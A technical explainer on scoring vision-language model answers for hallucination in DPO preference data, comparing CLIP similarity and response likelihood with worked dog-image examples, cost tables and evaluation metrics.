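# Labelling hallucinated answers in preference data with CLIP similarity and model likelihoods

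## What is being labelled, and why it is done automatically

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. It usually combines a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors, with a separately trained large language model, which processes those vectors along with the prompt. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard training recipe as two steps. Developers first train a few adapter layers to convert the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, then train the model on example conversations about images. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that maps images and texts to vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. Much of the research on hallucination uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this design from 2023 with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

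Vision-language models often describe things that are not in the picture. In this field, a hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support, and a faithful answer contains none. Ouali and colleagues illustrate three common types with a photograph of a black dog in an orange vest, standing on grass. One altered caption adds a small ball near the dog's feet, which is an invented object. Another makes the dog dark brown, which is a wrong attribute. The third has the dog sitting, which they class as a wrong relation.

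Other papers define the types differently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) counts actions as attributes. *HalLoc* (2025), which marks hallucinations word by word, treats "sleeping woman" as an attribute and "man holding an apple" as a relation, because the second involves two objects. It also adds a fourth type for a wrongly described scene. Results reported by type in different papers therefore do not always cover the same errors. Invented objects are the type everyone agrees on, and they are also the easiest to check by machine.

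### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the image shows a dog lying on grass and the prompt asks for a description. Answer A is "The dog is lying on the grass." Answer B is "The dog is lying on the grass next to a child," but there is no child in the image. A correct label marks A as chosen and B as rejected, and a swapped label does the reverse.

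The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Before it, developers first trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs themselves could do the same job:

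$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For a vision-language model, $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The model being trained has weights $\theta$ and assigns answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before DPO began. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference.

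Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r(y)$ the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive when the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when it has become less so. For a single pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

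The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The image enters the formula only through the model's own probabilities, so the label alone determines which answer becomes more probable.

Swapping the label on the dog pair changes the sign of the bracket. Answers A and B share their opening words, so the gradients for those words cancel. The remaining gradient comes from the choice after "grass" between stopping and continuing with "next to a child", and the swapped label trains the model to continue.

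The factor in front of the bracket can increase the harm from a swapped label. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is $\sigma(0)=0.5$ whether the label is correct or swapped. Suppose that training on other pairs has since made the model favour faithful answers, so that the implicit reward of A is now 2 higher than that of B. A correct label then has a weight of $\sigma(-2)\approx 0.12$, while a swapped label has a weight of $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, about seven times as large.

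The damage from random label errors seems modest. In a text-only experiment, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of labels before DPO training. The trained model's win rate against PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, fell from 83.0% to 81.5% and then 79.6%, still far above its 47.7% before DPO. Correcting for label errors can also help. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability weight for each comparison during training. With 10–30% of labels flipped, its language model had a higher win rate than one trained with plain DPO on clean labels.

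Random flips probably do less harm than an automatic scorer's errors, though, because the scorer repeats the same kind of mistake. If it gave longer answers higher scores, for example, it would choose B in every pair built like the dog pair, leaving few correct labels of that kind to offset the wrong ones.

### Ways to label a pair

People can label the answers, but detailed judgements take time. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) employed more than 50 annotators for two months to produce 120,000 comparison pairs. The annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. A single question with long answers took over eight minutes on average. A narrower task is much faster. Annotators for *DreamRealm* (2026) decided only whether an edited image supported a proposed answer, discarding samples they were unsure of,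 and processed 500 samples an hour.

A strong model can replace the annotators. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, collected answers to 82,400 instructions from a pool of 12 vision-language models, with at least four answers per instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, which gave 399,400 pairs. In their DPO training, the chosen answer is the one with the higher average across the three ratings, so it is not necessarily the more faithful one. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) still treats reliance on proprietary judges as a main weakness of DPO methods against hallucination, partly because text from an outside model differs from what the model in training would write. These judges also have their own biases and hallucinations.

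Another approach introduces the error deliberately, so no one has to judge which answer to reject. BPO, a 2024 dataset by Pi and colleagues, contains 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came either from a model given a weakened image or from a language model that inserted mistakes. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a variant in which a model first writes a full description of the image. The pipeline then replaces one sentence, usually a late one, with an opening that claims an absent object is present, and the model completes the passage from there.

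Planted errors are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not resemble the errors a model makes unprompted, and some turn out not to be errors. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on four slices of BPO. Training on the slice where automatic scores barely separated the two answers in a pair did not reduce hallucination the most, and they suspect that some of that slice's "rejected" answers were correct.

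Object detectors offer a more direct check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sample two answers from the model they intend to train and run a detector over the image. They prefer the answer with the smaller share of mentioned objects that the detector did not find, and discard ties because any label on them would be arbitrary. This method, which they call CHAIR-DPO, left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The chosen answer may still contain hallucinations, but proportionally fewer than the rejected one.

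In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues introduce SENTINEL, which works one sentence at a time and checks each object with two detectors. It labels an object as hallucinated if neither detector finds it, and ignores the object if only one does. They trained the same LLaVA model on just 8,600 pairs. Either method should flag the child in answer B, but neither would flag an answer that said the dog was standing up, because both check only whether objects are present.

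The remaining option is to give each answer a single number and choose the higher one. CLIP similarity is the cosine between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the answer. Response likelihood is the log-probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer. For either score, the gap, meaning the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, roughly indicates how clear-cut the label is. Ouali and colleagues built their training set of 750,000 pairs this way, using CLIP similarity and extra filters. Qiu and colleagues compute both scores for already labelled pairs and use the gaps to decide how much weight each pair gets in training. Their work is still the most useful source on how much compute the scores take and how often they match existing labels.

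### What the labels cost

Qiu and colleagues estimate the computing time on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, for 180,000 pairs:

| Step | A100 hours |
|---|---|
| Scoring with CLIP similarity | 0.7 |
| Scoring with response likelihood | 40 |
| Training a reward model | 241.9 |
| Scoring with the trained reward model | 40 |

CLIP takes about 0.014 seconds to score a pair, and likelihood scoring takes about 0.8 seconds. Likelihood scoring takes as long as scoring with a reward model, so its only saving is that no reward model has to be trained. Training one also requires labelled comparisons, which are in short supply. CLIP saves scoring time as well, taking less than a fiftieth as long as either of the other methods.

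Human labelling can be closer in cost to automatic labelling than many papers suggest. Li and colleagues put GPT-4V's ratings at $0.004 per instruction, against $0.50 per sample for LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier dataset with human labels. But the annotation service for *DreamRealm* charged CNY 0.0568 per sample, which is less than one US cent. At that rate, checking both answers in 180,000 pairs would cost roughly CNY 20,000 and take 720 annotator-hours. Many research groups could afford this, if each check is only a quick yes or no.

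The stronger argument for automatic labelling may be that it is easy to repeat. A model's answers change as it trains, and Compagnoni and colleagues point out that their procedure can run again on new answers after each round. Hiring annotators for every round takes much more work than an hour of CLIP scoring.

### Measuring the scorers and the trained models

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a scorer ranks the answer marked as better above the other. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn faithful answer outscores a randomly drawn hallucinated one, with ties counting half. Chance is 50% for both, but they can differ a lot on the same scores. Suppose a scorer gives the dog answers 0.31 for A and 0.28 for B, and for a cluttered kitchen gives the faithful answer 0.24 and the hallucinated one 0.22. Both pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. AUROC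 compares every faithful answer with every hallucinated one, even when they describe different images. The faithful kitchen answer scores below the hallucinated dog answer, so only three of the four comparisons are correct, and AUROC is 75%.

For labelling pairs, the first number matters more, since the two answers always share an image. AUROC matters when a single cut-off has to separate good answers from bad ones across a whole dataset. Neither is more reliable than the labels behind it, because a scorer that correctly disagrees with a wrong label is counted as wrong.

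Other measures apply to the answers of a trained model. CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), counts mentioned objects that are not in the image. It comes in two versions, the share of object mentions that are hallucinated and the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. *AMBER* (2023), a benchmark that many later papers use, reports CHAIR per response along with two companions. HalRate is the share of responses with at least one hallucination, and object coverage is the share of the image's annotated objects that a response mentions. If $R$ is the set of objects in a response and $G$ the set of annotated objects, *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) writes the AMBER versions as

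$$\mathrm{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R|},\qquad \mathrm{Cover}=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|G|}$$

For the dog image, let the annotated objects be the dog and the grass, and add a third, very short answer:

| Response | Objects mentioned | CHAIR | Any hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog is lying on the grass." | dog, grass | 0 | no | 2 of 2 |
| "The dog is lying on the grass next to a child." | dog, grass, child | 1/3 | yes | 2 of 2 |
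| "A dog." | dog | 0 | no | 1 of 2 |

HalRate over the three responses is 33%, and average coverage is 83%. CHAIR is 11% when averaged over responses, as AMBER does, and 17% when calculated over all six object mentions. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

The third answer has a perfect CHAIR score because it describes almost nothing, so a low hallucination rate has to be judged together with coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues report that REVERSE, a competing method, cut HalRate on AMBER from 35.0% to 10.2% when applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, but coverage fell from 51.7% to 26.9%. No version of CHAIR-DPO reached as low a HalRate on that model.

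## How CLIP similarity scores an answer

CLIP has separate networks for images and text, so scoring a preference pair takes three runs, one for the image and one for each answer. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models. Its image network divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, passes them through 12 transformer layers and outputs a single vector of 512 numbers. The text network splits the answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through its own 12 layers. It also outputs a single vector of 512 numbers, taken from the position of an end marker after the last token.

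For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $t$, the similarity is

$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Suppose answer A in the dog pair has a similarity of 0.31 and answer B, which adds the child, has 0.29. CLIP then picks A, with a score gap of 0.02.

Hessel and colleagues turned this cosine into a measure of caption quality:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(v,t),\,0\big)$$

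They also began every caption with "A photo depicts", which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. Multiplying by 2.5 doesn't change the order of the scores, and they never observed a negative cosine, so CLIPScore ranks two answers exactly as the plain cosine does. The factor does change the size of the gap, so the dog answers, at 0.775 and 0.725, are 0.05 apart, while in papers that multiply the cosine by 100 they would be 2 apart.

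### The training loss and its ideal score

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions from the web. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and calculates the similarity of every image to every text. With $s_{ij}=\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau$ as the scaled similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

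The first term is small when the model can pick out the right text for an image from the whole batch, and the second is small when it can pick out the right image for a text. The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in cosine similarity affects the loss. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, caps the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100.

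Bayes' rule shows what score would minimise this loss. Take one image $x$ and the $N$ texts in its batch. One text is the caption of $x$, so it comes from the distribution $p(y\mid x)$. The others belong to other images, so they come from $p(y)$, the distribution of captions in general. If each text is equally likely to be the match beforehand, the probability that it is text $k$ is

$$P(k)=\frac{p(y_k\mid x)/p(y_k)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

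The first term of the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these, which requires $e^{s}$ to be proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. That still leaves the score free to shift by an amount that depends on the image. The second term allows only shifts that depend on the text, so to satisfy both, the shift has to be a constant $c$:

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c$$

*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states this result formally. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of image and text, and its average over matching pairs is their mutual information. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) accordingly describes CLIP training as raising a lower bound on the mutual information between the two vectors.

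Dividing by $p(y)$ keeps a text from scoring higher just because it is common. Suppose one caption in 50 is "a nice photo", whatever the picture shows. Its ratio is 1, and the logarithm is 0. Suppose also that "a dog in an orange vest" is the caption of one picture in a million overall, but of one in 100 pictures of such a dog. Even for those pictures, it is less probable than "a nice photo", but its ratio is 10,000 and the logarithm is 9.2.

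The ideal score would also penalise the child in answer B. The two answers share their opening words, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the added phrase:

$$s^*(x,B)-s^*(x,A)\approx\log\frac{p(\text{next to a child}\mid\text{opening},x)}{p(\text{next to a child}\mid\text{opening})}$$

Suppose one in 20 captions with this opening goes on to mention a child, but only one in 2,000 does when the picture has no child. B then scores 4.6 lower than A.

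Real encoders only approximate this score. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) explains in a review of the theory that vectors with $d$ numbers cannot reproduce the ideal scores exactly once the table of scores is complex enough (once its rank exceeds $d+1$). The ideal score is also minus infinity for an image and a text that never occur together, and no cosine can take that value. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) takes this mismatch as strong evidence that contrastive models do not need to learn pointwise mutual information to produce useful vectors. The ideal score is therefore best read as the direction in which training pushes, and a high CLIP similarity should not be treated as a measured probability ratio.

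### Why the gap is so small

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, even though their data included captions unrelated to the image. Two answers about the same picture usually share most of their content, so their scores fall within a small part of that range. A gap of 0.02 between them is therefore more meaningful than it looks on the full scale.

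The loss also does little to encourage larger cosine gaps. With the multiplier at its cap of 100, a cosine gap of 0.02 becomes a gap of 2 in the scores. If A and B were the only texts in a batch, A would get 88% of the probability. Even the ideal penalty of 4.6 for the child would correspond to a cosine gap of only 0.046.

Small gaps are unreliable because irrelevant differences in wording can produce them too. Suppose the text vectors of A and B have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, so the difference between them has a length of about 0.32. If that difference pointed in a random direction in 512 dimensions, it would typically change the similarity to the image by about 0.014. A gap of 0.02 is therefore weak evidence for any single pair, so some labelling methods keep only pairs with large gaps.

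### One vector for the whole answer

The loss compares whole captions, and most of the wrong captions in a batch describe entirely different pictures. The encoder can usually find the right caption for the dog photograph just from the mention of a dog and grass. To reject a caption with the same dog and grass and one false detail, the encoder would have to represent that detail, but such captions are rarely in the batch.

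In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) found that adding one plausible but wrong detail to a short, correct description raised its CLIP score more often than not. They attribute this to the same feature of training, which aligns full sentences with images but does not separately align the individual objects and relations. This matters for labelling because answer B is this kind of text.

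Relations are even harder for CLIP to capture. "A dog chasing a child" and "a child chasing a dog" contain the same words, but few other captions in a training batch reuse those words, so training does little to teach CLIP that their order matters. Researchers often compare CLIP to a bag of words for this reason. Kargi and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the image and text vectors may each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but that the cosine between them does not reliably reflect it.

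A single vector can also undervalue true details. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three increasingly detailed captions, in which the third has a lower similarity than the second. It explains that CLIP's encoders focus on the main objects and neglect the background. CLIP may therefore mark the longer of two answers as rejected even when it describes the background accurately, and DPO would then train the model to leave such details out.

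### Long answers

OpenAI's CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that this is three or four sentences. Detailed descriptions are often about twice as long. In the four long-caption datasets they examined, the average caption length ranges from 131 to 174 tokens. Qiu and colleagues encode each answer from the beginning up to the limit and discard the rest. If two answers are identical up to that point and one then mentions a child who isn't in the image, the gap between their similarities is zero.

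This blind spot matters because earlier studies, cited by Feng and colleagues, found that hallucinations became more frequent towards the end of a description. Feng and colleagues also found that models mention smaller objects later on. Part of the rise in hallucinations may be measurement error. When they checked the objects that CHAIR had flagged as hallucinated in LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 images, they found that over 55% of the flags were unjustified, often because the reference captions had left out something that was in the image.

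Text within the limit also affects the score unequally. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) puts CLIP's effective text length at under 20 tokens, because most of its training captions were short. Lavoie and colleagues tested the effect of position by taking the first two sentences of long captions, about 47 tokens on average, and inserting copies of "This is a photo." in front, which moved the informative words further back without adding information. All four encoders they tried became less accurate at retrieval, which is finding the matching image or caption in a collection. A hallucination in the third sentence may therefore have little effect on the score even when the encoder processes it.

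### Questions and visible text

The CLIP score depends on the image and the answer, not the question. This hardly matters when the request is to describe the picture. But for "Is there a child in the picture?", CLIP has to compare the image with "Yes" and "No", neither of which describes anything visible. CLIP can also give a higher score to a true statement that doesn't answer the question. Asked what the dog is lying on, a model might reply "It is a black dog in an orange vest", and CLIP could rank that above "Grass". Qiu and colleagues make this point about their own use of CLIP, and in their data it ranks captions better than it ranks answers to questions.

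Some answers also depend on facts that are not in the picture. Hessel and colleagues found CLIPScore of little use for news captions. For a photograph of a room, "The dining room at Elle Decor" scored higher than a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The second caption was closer to the original, but a viewer could not confirm it from the photograph.

Writing in the image causes the opposite problem by making a match too easy. The CLIP paper reports that the model learned to recognise written words in pictures. The ideal score explains why, because a caption that repeats the words on a sign or a book cover is far more probable for that picture than for others, so its ratio is very large. If a poster behind the dog had the word "child" on it, answer B might gain enough similarity to beat A, even with no child in the scene.

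### Scoring smaller pieces

The simplest way around the length limit is to score each sentence separately. In Deng, Zhao and colleagues' *Efficient Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), LLaVA-1.5-13B writes two descriptions of each image. It picks each word from a mixture of two probability distributions, one calculated with the image and one without it. The description generated with less weight on the distribution without the image is first labelled as chosen, and the other as rejected. The pipeline then splits any sentence that is too long, averages CLIP similarity over the sentences of each description, and swaps the labels if the rejected description has the higher average.

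Every sentence now affects the score, regardless of its position, but averaging reduces the effect of each error. If one sentence in five is false and scores 0.05 lower than a faithful version would, the average falls by 0.01. Averaging doesn't change the scores for the dog pair, because each answer is a single sentence.

F-CLIPScore goes down to single nouns. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, extract the nouns $n_1,\dots,n_N$ from a text $s$ with an ordinary grammar parser, score each one against the image, and average the results together with the score of the full text:

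$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Let the similarities be 0.26 for "dog", 0.22 for "grass" and 0.15 for "child", and leave out the factor of 2.5:

| Text | Full text | Nouns | F-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.31 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.263 |
| Answer B | 0.29 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.15 | 0.230 |
| Answer A plus a real collar | 0.31 | 0.26, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.243 |

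The gap between A and B grows from 0.02 to 0.033 because CLIP now compares the word "child" alone with the image. On one benchmark of planted object errors, this change raised CLIP's accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training.

In the last row, the dog really is wearing a collar, but mentioning it lowers the total because a collar is small and its noun scores below the average of the other parts. F-CLIPScore thus tends to give higher scores to answers that name only a few prominent objects. Scoring nouns also doesn't help detect wrong attributes or relations, because "a dark brown dog" and "a black dog" contain the same noun, as do "a sitting dog" and "a lying dog".

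Feng and colleagues encode crops of individual objects and regions along with the full image, and individual sentences along with the full caption. A small background object then has its own crop to match. For each piece of text, they measure how much of its vector a combination of the most similar image vectors can reproduce. With only one image vector, this is the ordinary cosine. CLIP-Precision is the average over the text pieces, and it should fall when a caption contains hallucinations. CLIP-Recall swaps the roles of image and text, so it should fall when a caption omits things. But the crops came from boxes that people had drawn for the Visual Genome dataset. Labelling new images this way would require a detector, and checking the objects directly may then be simpler.

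The usual fix for questions is to rewrite the question and answer as a statement before scoring. "What is the dog lying on?" with the answers "grass" and "sand" becomes "The dog is lying on grass" and "The dog is lying on sand", which CLIP can compare with the picture. This helps less with yes-or-no questions. "There is a child in the picture" and "There is no child in the picture" share almost all their words, and web captions rarely mention what is absent, so CLIP's training data contains few examples of what "no" means. The rewriting also needs a language model, which adds computation and can introduce mistakes.

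### Newer encoders

Many recent models build on SigLIP, a contrastive encoder that Google introduced in 2023. It treats every image and text in a batch as a separate yes-or-no question about whether they match. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) writes its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(\tau\,v_i\cdot t_j+b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 otherwise, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\tau$ multiplies the similarity, whereas CLIP's temperature divides it. SigLIP's loss makes training less dependent on very large batches. Each batch has $N-1$ mismatched pairs for every matching one, so the best possible value inside the brackets is the same pointwise mutual information minus $\log(N-1)$. SigLIP's ideal ranking of answers is therefore the same as CLIP's.

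SigLIP 2 (2025) adds training tasks on parts of the image, such as predicting hidden patches. According to *FineViT* (2026), the aim is to make the image encoder retain local detail. Text remains a weak point, as both SigLIP models read at most 64 tokens and, in Lavoie and colleagues' tests, lost more accuracy than CLIP when the informative words came later in the caption. Swapping a caption's first two sentences lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy by 8.5%, the largest drop.

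Long-CLIP extends CLIP's text window from 77 to 248 tokens and trains further on long captions. The longer window fits most descriptions, but Lavoie and colleagues found that the model still relies on a caption's first sentence. Moving that sentence to fourth place reduced retrieval accuracy by 9.7%, and deleting it reduced accuracy by 17.1%. Long captions usually begin with a summary, so the model could learn to match images from that sentence alone. They trained DeBias-CLIP without the summary, sampling from the remaining sentences in any order and adding padding before them. It needs no additional parameters and is much less sensitive to sentence order. This is probably the most useful long-text change for labelling, since hallucinations can occur anywhere in an answer.

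Other work from 2026 tries to make the score respond to details. *No Hard Negatives Required* trains SigLIP on noun phrases as well as full captions. *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* trains SigLIP further so that the difference between two images corresponds to the difference between their texts. The resulting encoder corrects some of SigLIP's errors on Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order.

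Kargi and colleagues' CS-CLIP addresses the dog problem most directly. Its training splits each caption into objects and relations and pairs each piece with a slightly altered false version, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". The encoder learns to score the true piece higher. On their main test of added details, the share of correct rankings rose from 34.0% to 76.4%. Without the altered versions, it rose only to 47.7%, so these near-copies, which ordinary batches lack, seem to account for most of the gain. Average accuracy on standard image classification fell from 63.6% to 59.9%. Scoring still takes one vector per text and one cosine, so CS-CLIP could replace CLIP in a labelling pipeline with no extra computation per pair.

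A larger encoder alone may not help. Qiu and colleagues replaced their CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with the 8-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP. The model they trained then hallucinated more often when the likelihood scores came from LLaVA-1.5 and less often when they came from the newer LLaVA-OneVision. But they used the similarities only to weight pairs that already had labels, so a larger encoder might matter more when the similarities determine the labels.

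## How a vision-language model's likelihood scores an answer

A vision-language model writes by estimating how probable every possible next token is, picking one, and repeating. The same estimates can score an answer that already exists, whoever wrote it. The model receives the image, the question and the finished answer. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the scoring program keeps only the probability of the token that actually comes next. Adding up the logarithms gives the response likelihood. For an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

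$$S_{\text{sum}}=\log P(y\mid x,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. As Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, point out, the model can process all positions in parallel because the whole answer is there from the start. Generation has to finish one token before it can begin the next, so scoring an answer is quicker than writing it.

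Made-up numbers for the dog pair illustrate the calculation. Answer A, "The dog is lying on the grass.", has 8 tokens including the full stop. Answer B, which adds "next to a child", has 12. The seven tokens they share contribute −3.4 to both sums. After "grass", the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.55 and "next" 0.37. The full stop adds −0.6, so A's sum is −4.0. The last five tokens of B add −2.0, so its sum is −5.4. The gap of 1.4 means that A is about four times as probable as B.

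### Short answers and long answers

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. That happens to help with the dog pair, but true details lower the sum too. "The dog is lying on the grass in an orange vest" would probably score lower than A, although both are faithful. Training on such labels would teach a model to stop early. Its CHAIR score might then improve while its object coverage fell.

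The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})$$

This reverses the label on the dog pair, because B's average (−0.45) is higher than A's (−0.50). After "next", "to" is almost certain and "a" is likely, and these predictable tokens raise B's average. The invented child lowers it, but not enough to offset them.

*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found the same pattern in multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. Summed log-probabilities tended to penalise longer answers, and dividing by length frequently over-corrected and favoured them. The paper's alternative combines each candidate's likelihood with an explicit prior over answer length. It needs no extra runs of the model and showed less length bias than either standard score. For preference data, comparing only answers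 of similar length may be a simpler precaution.

Averages also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The blog post *multiple choice normalization*, from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, explains that two models can assign the same probability to a sentence but give it different averages because one uses more tokens. If another tokenizer split "child" in two, B's average would rise to −0.42, though its sum would stay the same. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this problem but doesn't fix the ranking of the dog pair. A has 30 bytes and B has 46, so their per-byte averages are −0.133 and −0.117, and B still scores higher.

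The score also tends to be higher when the picture is familiar to the model. In *Seeing is Believing*, Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024) tested three models, including LLaVA-1.5, on COCO, an image collection that developers often use to fine-tune such models, and on NoCaps images of objects that COCO lacks. All three had higher average sentence likelihoods on COCO. A fixed cut-off on the score would therefore reject more answers about unfamiliar pictures, whether or not they were faithful. The difference in score between two answers about the same picture should be less affected.

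### The language prior

Part of every likelihood has nothing to do with the image. Bayes' rule separates it from the rest:

$$\log P(y\mid x,q)=\log P(y\mid q)+\log\frac{P(x\mid y,q)}{P(x\mid q)}$$

The term $\log P(y\mid q)$ is the language prior, which measures how probable the answer is given the question without the image. The other term measures how well the answer and the image go together. A phrase that often follows the preceding words has a high prior, which raises its score whether or not the image supports it. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "fork" after "a plate with a knife and", with or without a fork in the image.

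Suppose the sums without the image are −9.0 for A and −10.0 for B. The image then contributes 5.0 to A and 4.6 to B:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 | 12 | |
| Sum with the image | −4.0 | −5.4 | 1.4 |
| Average with the image | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Sum without the image | −9.0 | −10.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum with the image minus sum without | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

The plain sum therefore scores the right answer higher mostly because of the prior, which accounts for 1.0 of the 1.4 gap. Only 0.4 comes from the picture.

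In *MASS*, Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested the prior directly with 723 greyscale pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables. For each picture, they compared the likelihood of a true caption, such as "This tomato is gray", with that of a false one naming the natural colour. A model that relied on the picture should always give the true caption the higher likelihood. But for about a third of the kinds, the captioning model OFA gave the false captions a higher average likelihood.

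A strong prior can also make a scorer look better than it is. Lin and colleagues gave BLIP, a captioning model, images of random noise and had it pick the true caption by likelihood alone. On a test with one true caption and four shuffled versions of it, BLIP was right 99.1% of the time without the real picture, because shuffled captions are improbable for any picture. On SugarCrepe, whose false captions are fluent, it scored 71–77%, compared with 50% for chance. High accuracy on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a scorer uses the image. Running the same test without the image shows how much of the accuracy comes from the text.

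### Subtracting the prior

The obvious correction is to subtract the prior from the likelihood. How much to subtract depends on the answers that the scorer will have to compare. Lin and colleagues assume that the pictures that go with a given text stay the same between training and use, but that the mix of texts may change. If $P_{\text{use}}$ describes the texts the scorer meets in use, then

$$P_{\text{use}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(x\mid y)\,P_{\text{use}}(y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{use}}(y)}{P(y)}$$

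If the mix is the same as in training, the fraction is 1 and the plain likelihood is the best score. If all candidate texts are equally likely beforehand, the best score divides by $P(y)$. A setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 covers the cases in between. With the question included, the score is

$$S_\alpha=\log P(y\mid x,q)-\alpha\log P(y\mid q)$$

At $\alpha=1$, this score is the pointwise mutual information of image and answer, which is also the ideal score under CLIP's training objective, up to a constant. For the dog pair, the gap is $1.4-\alpha$, so A scores higher for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

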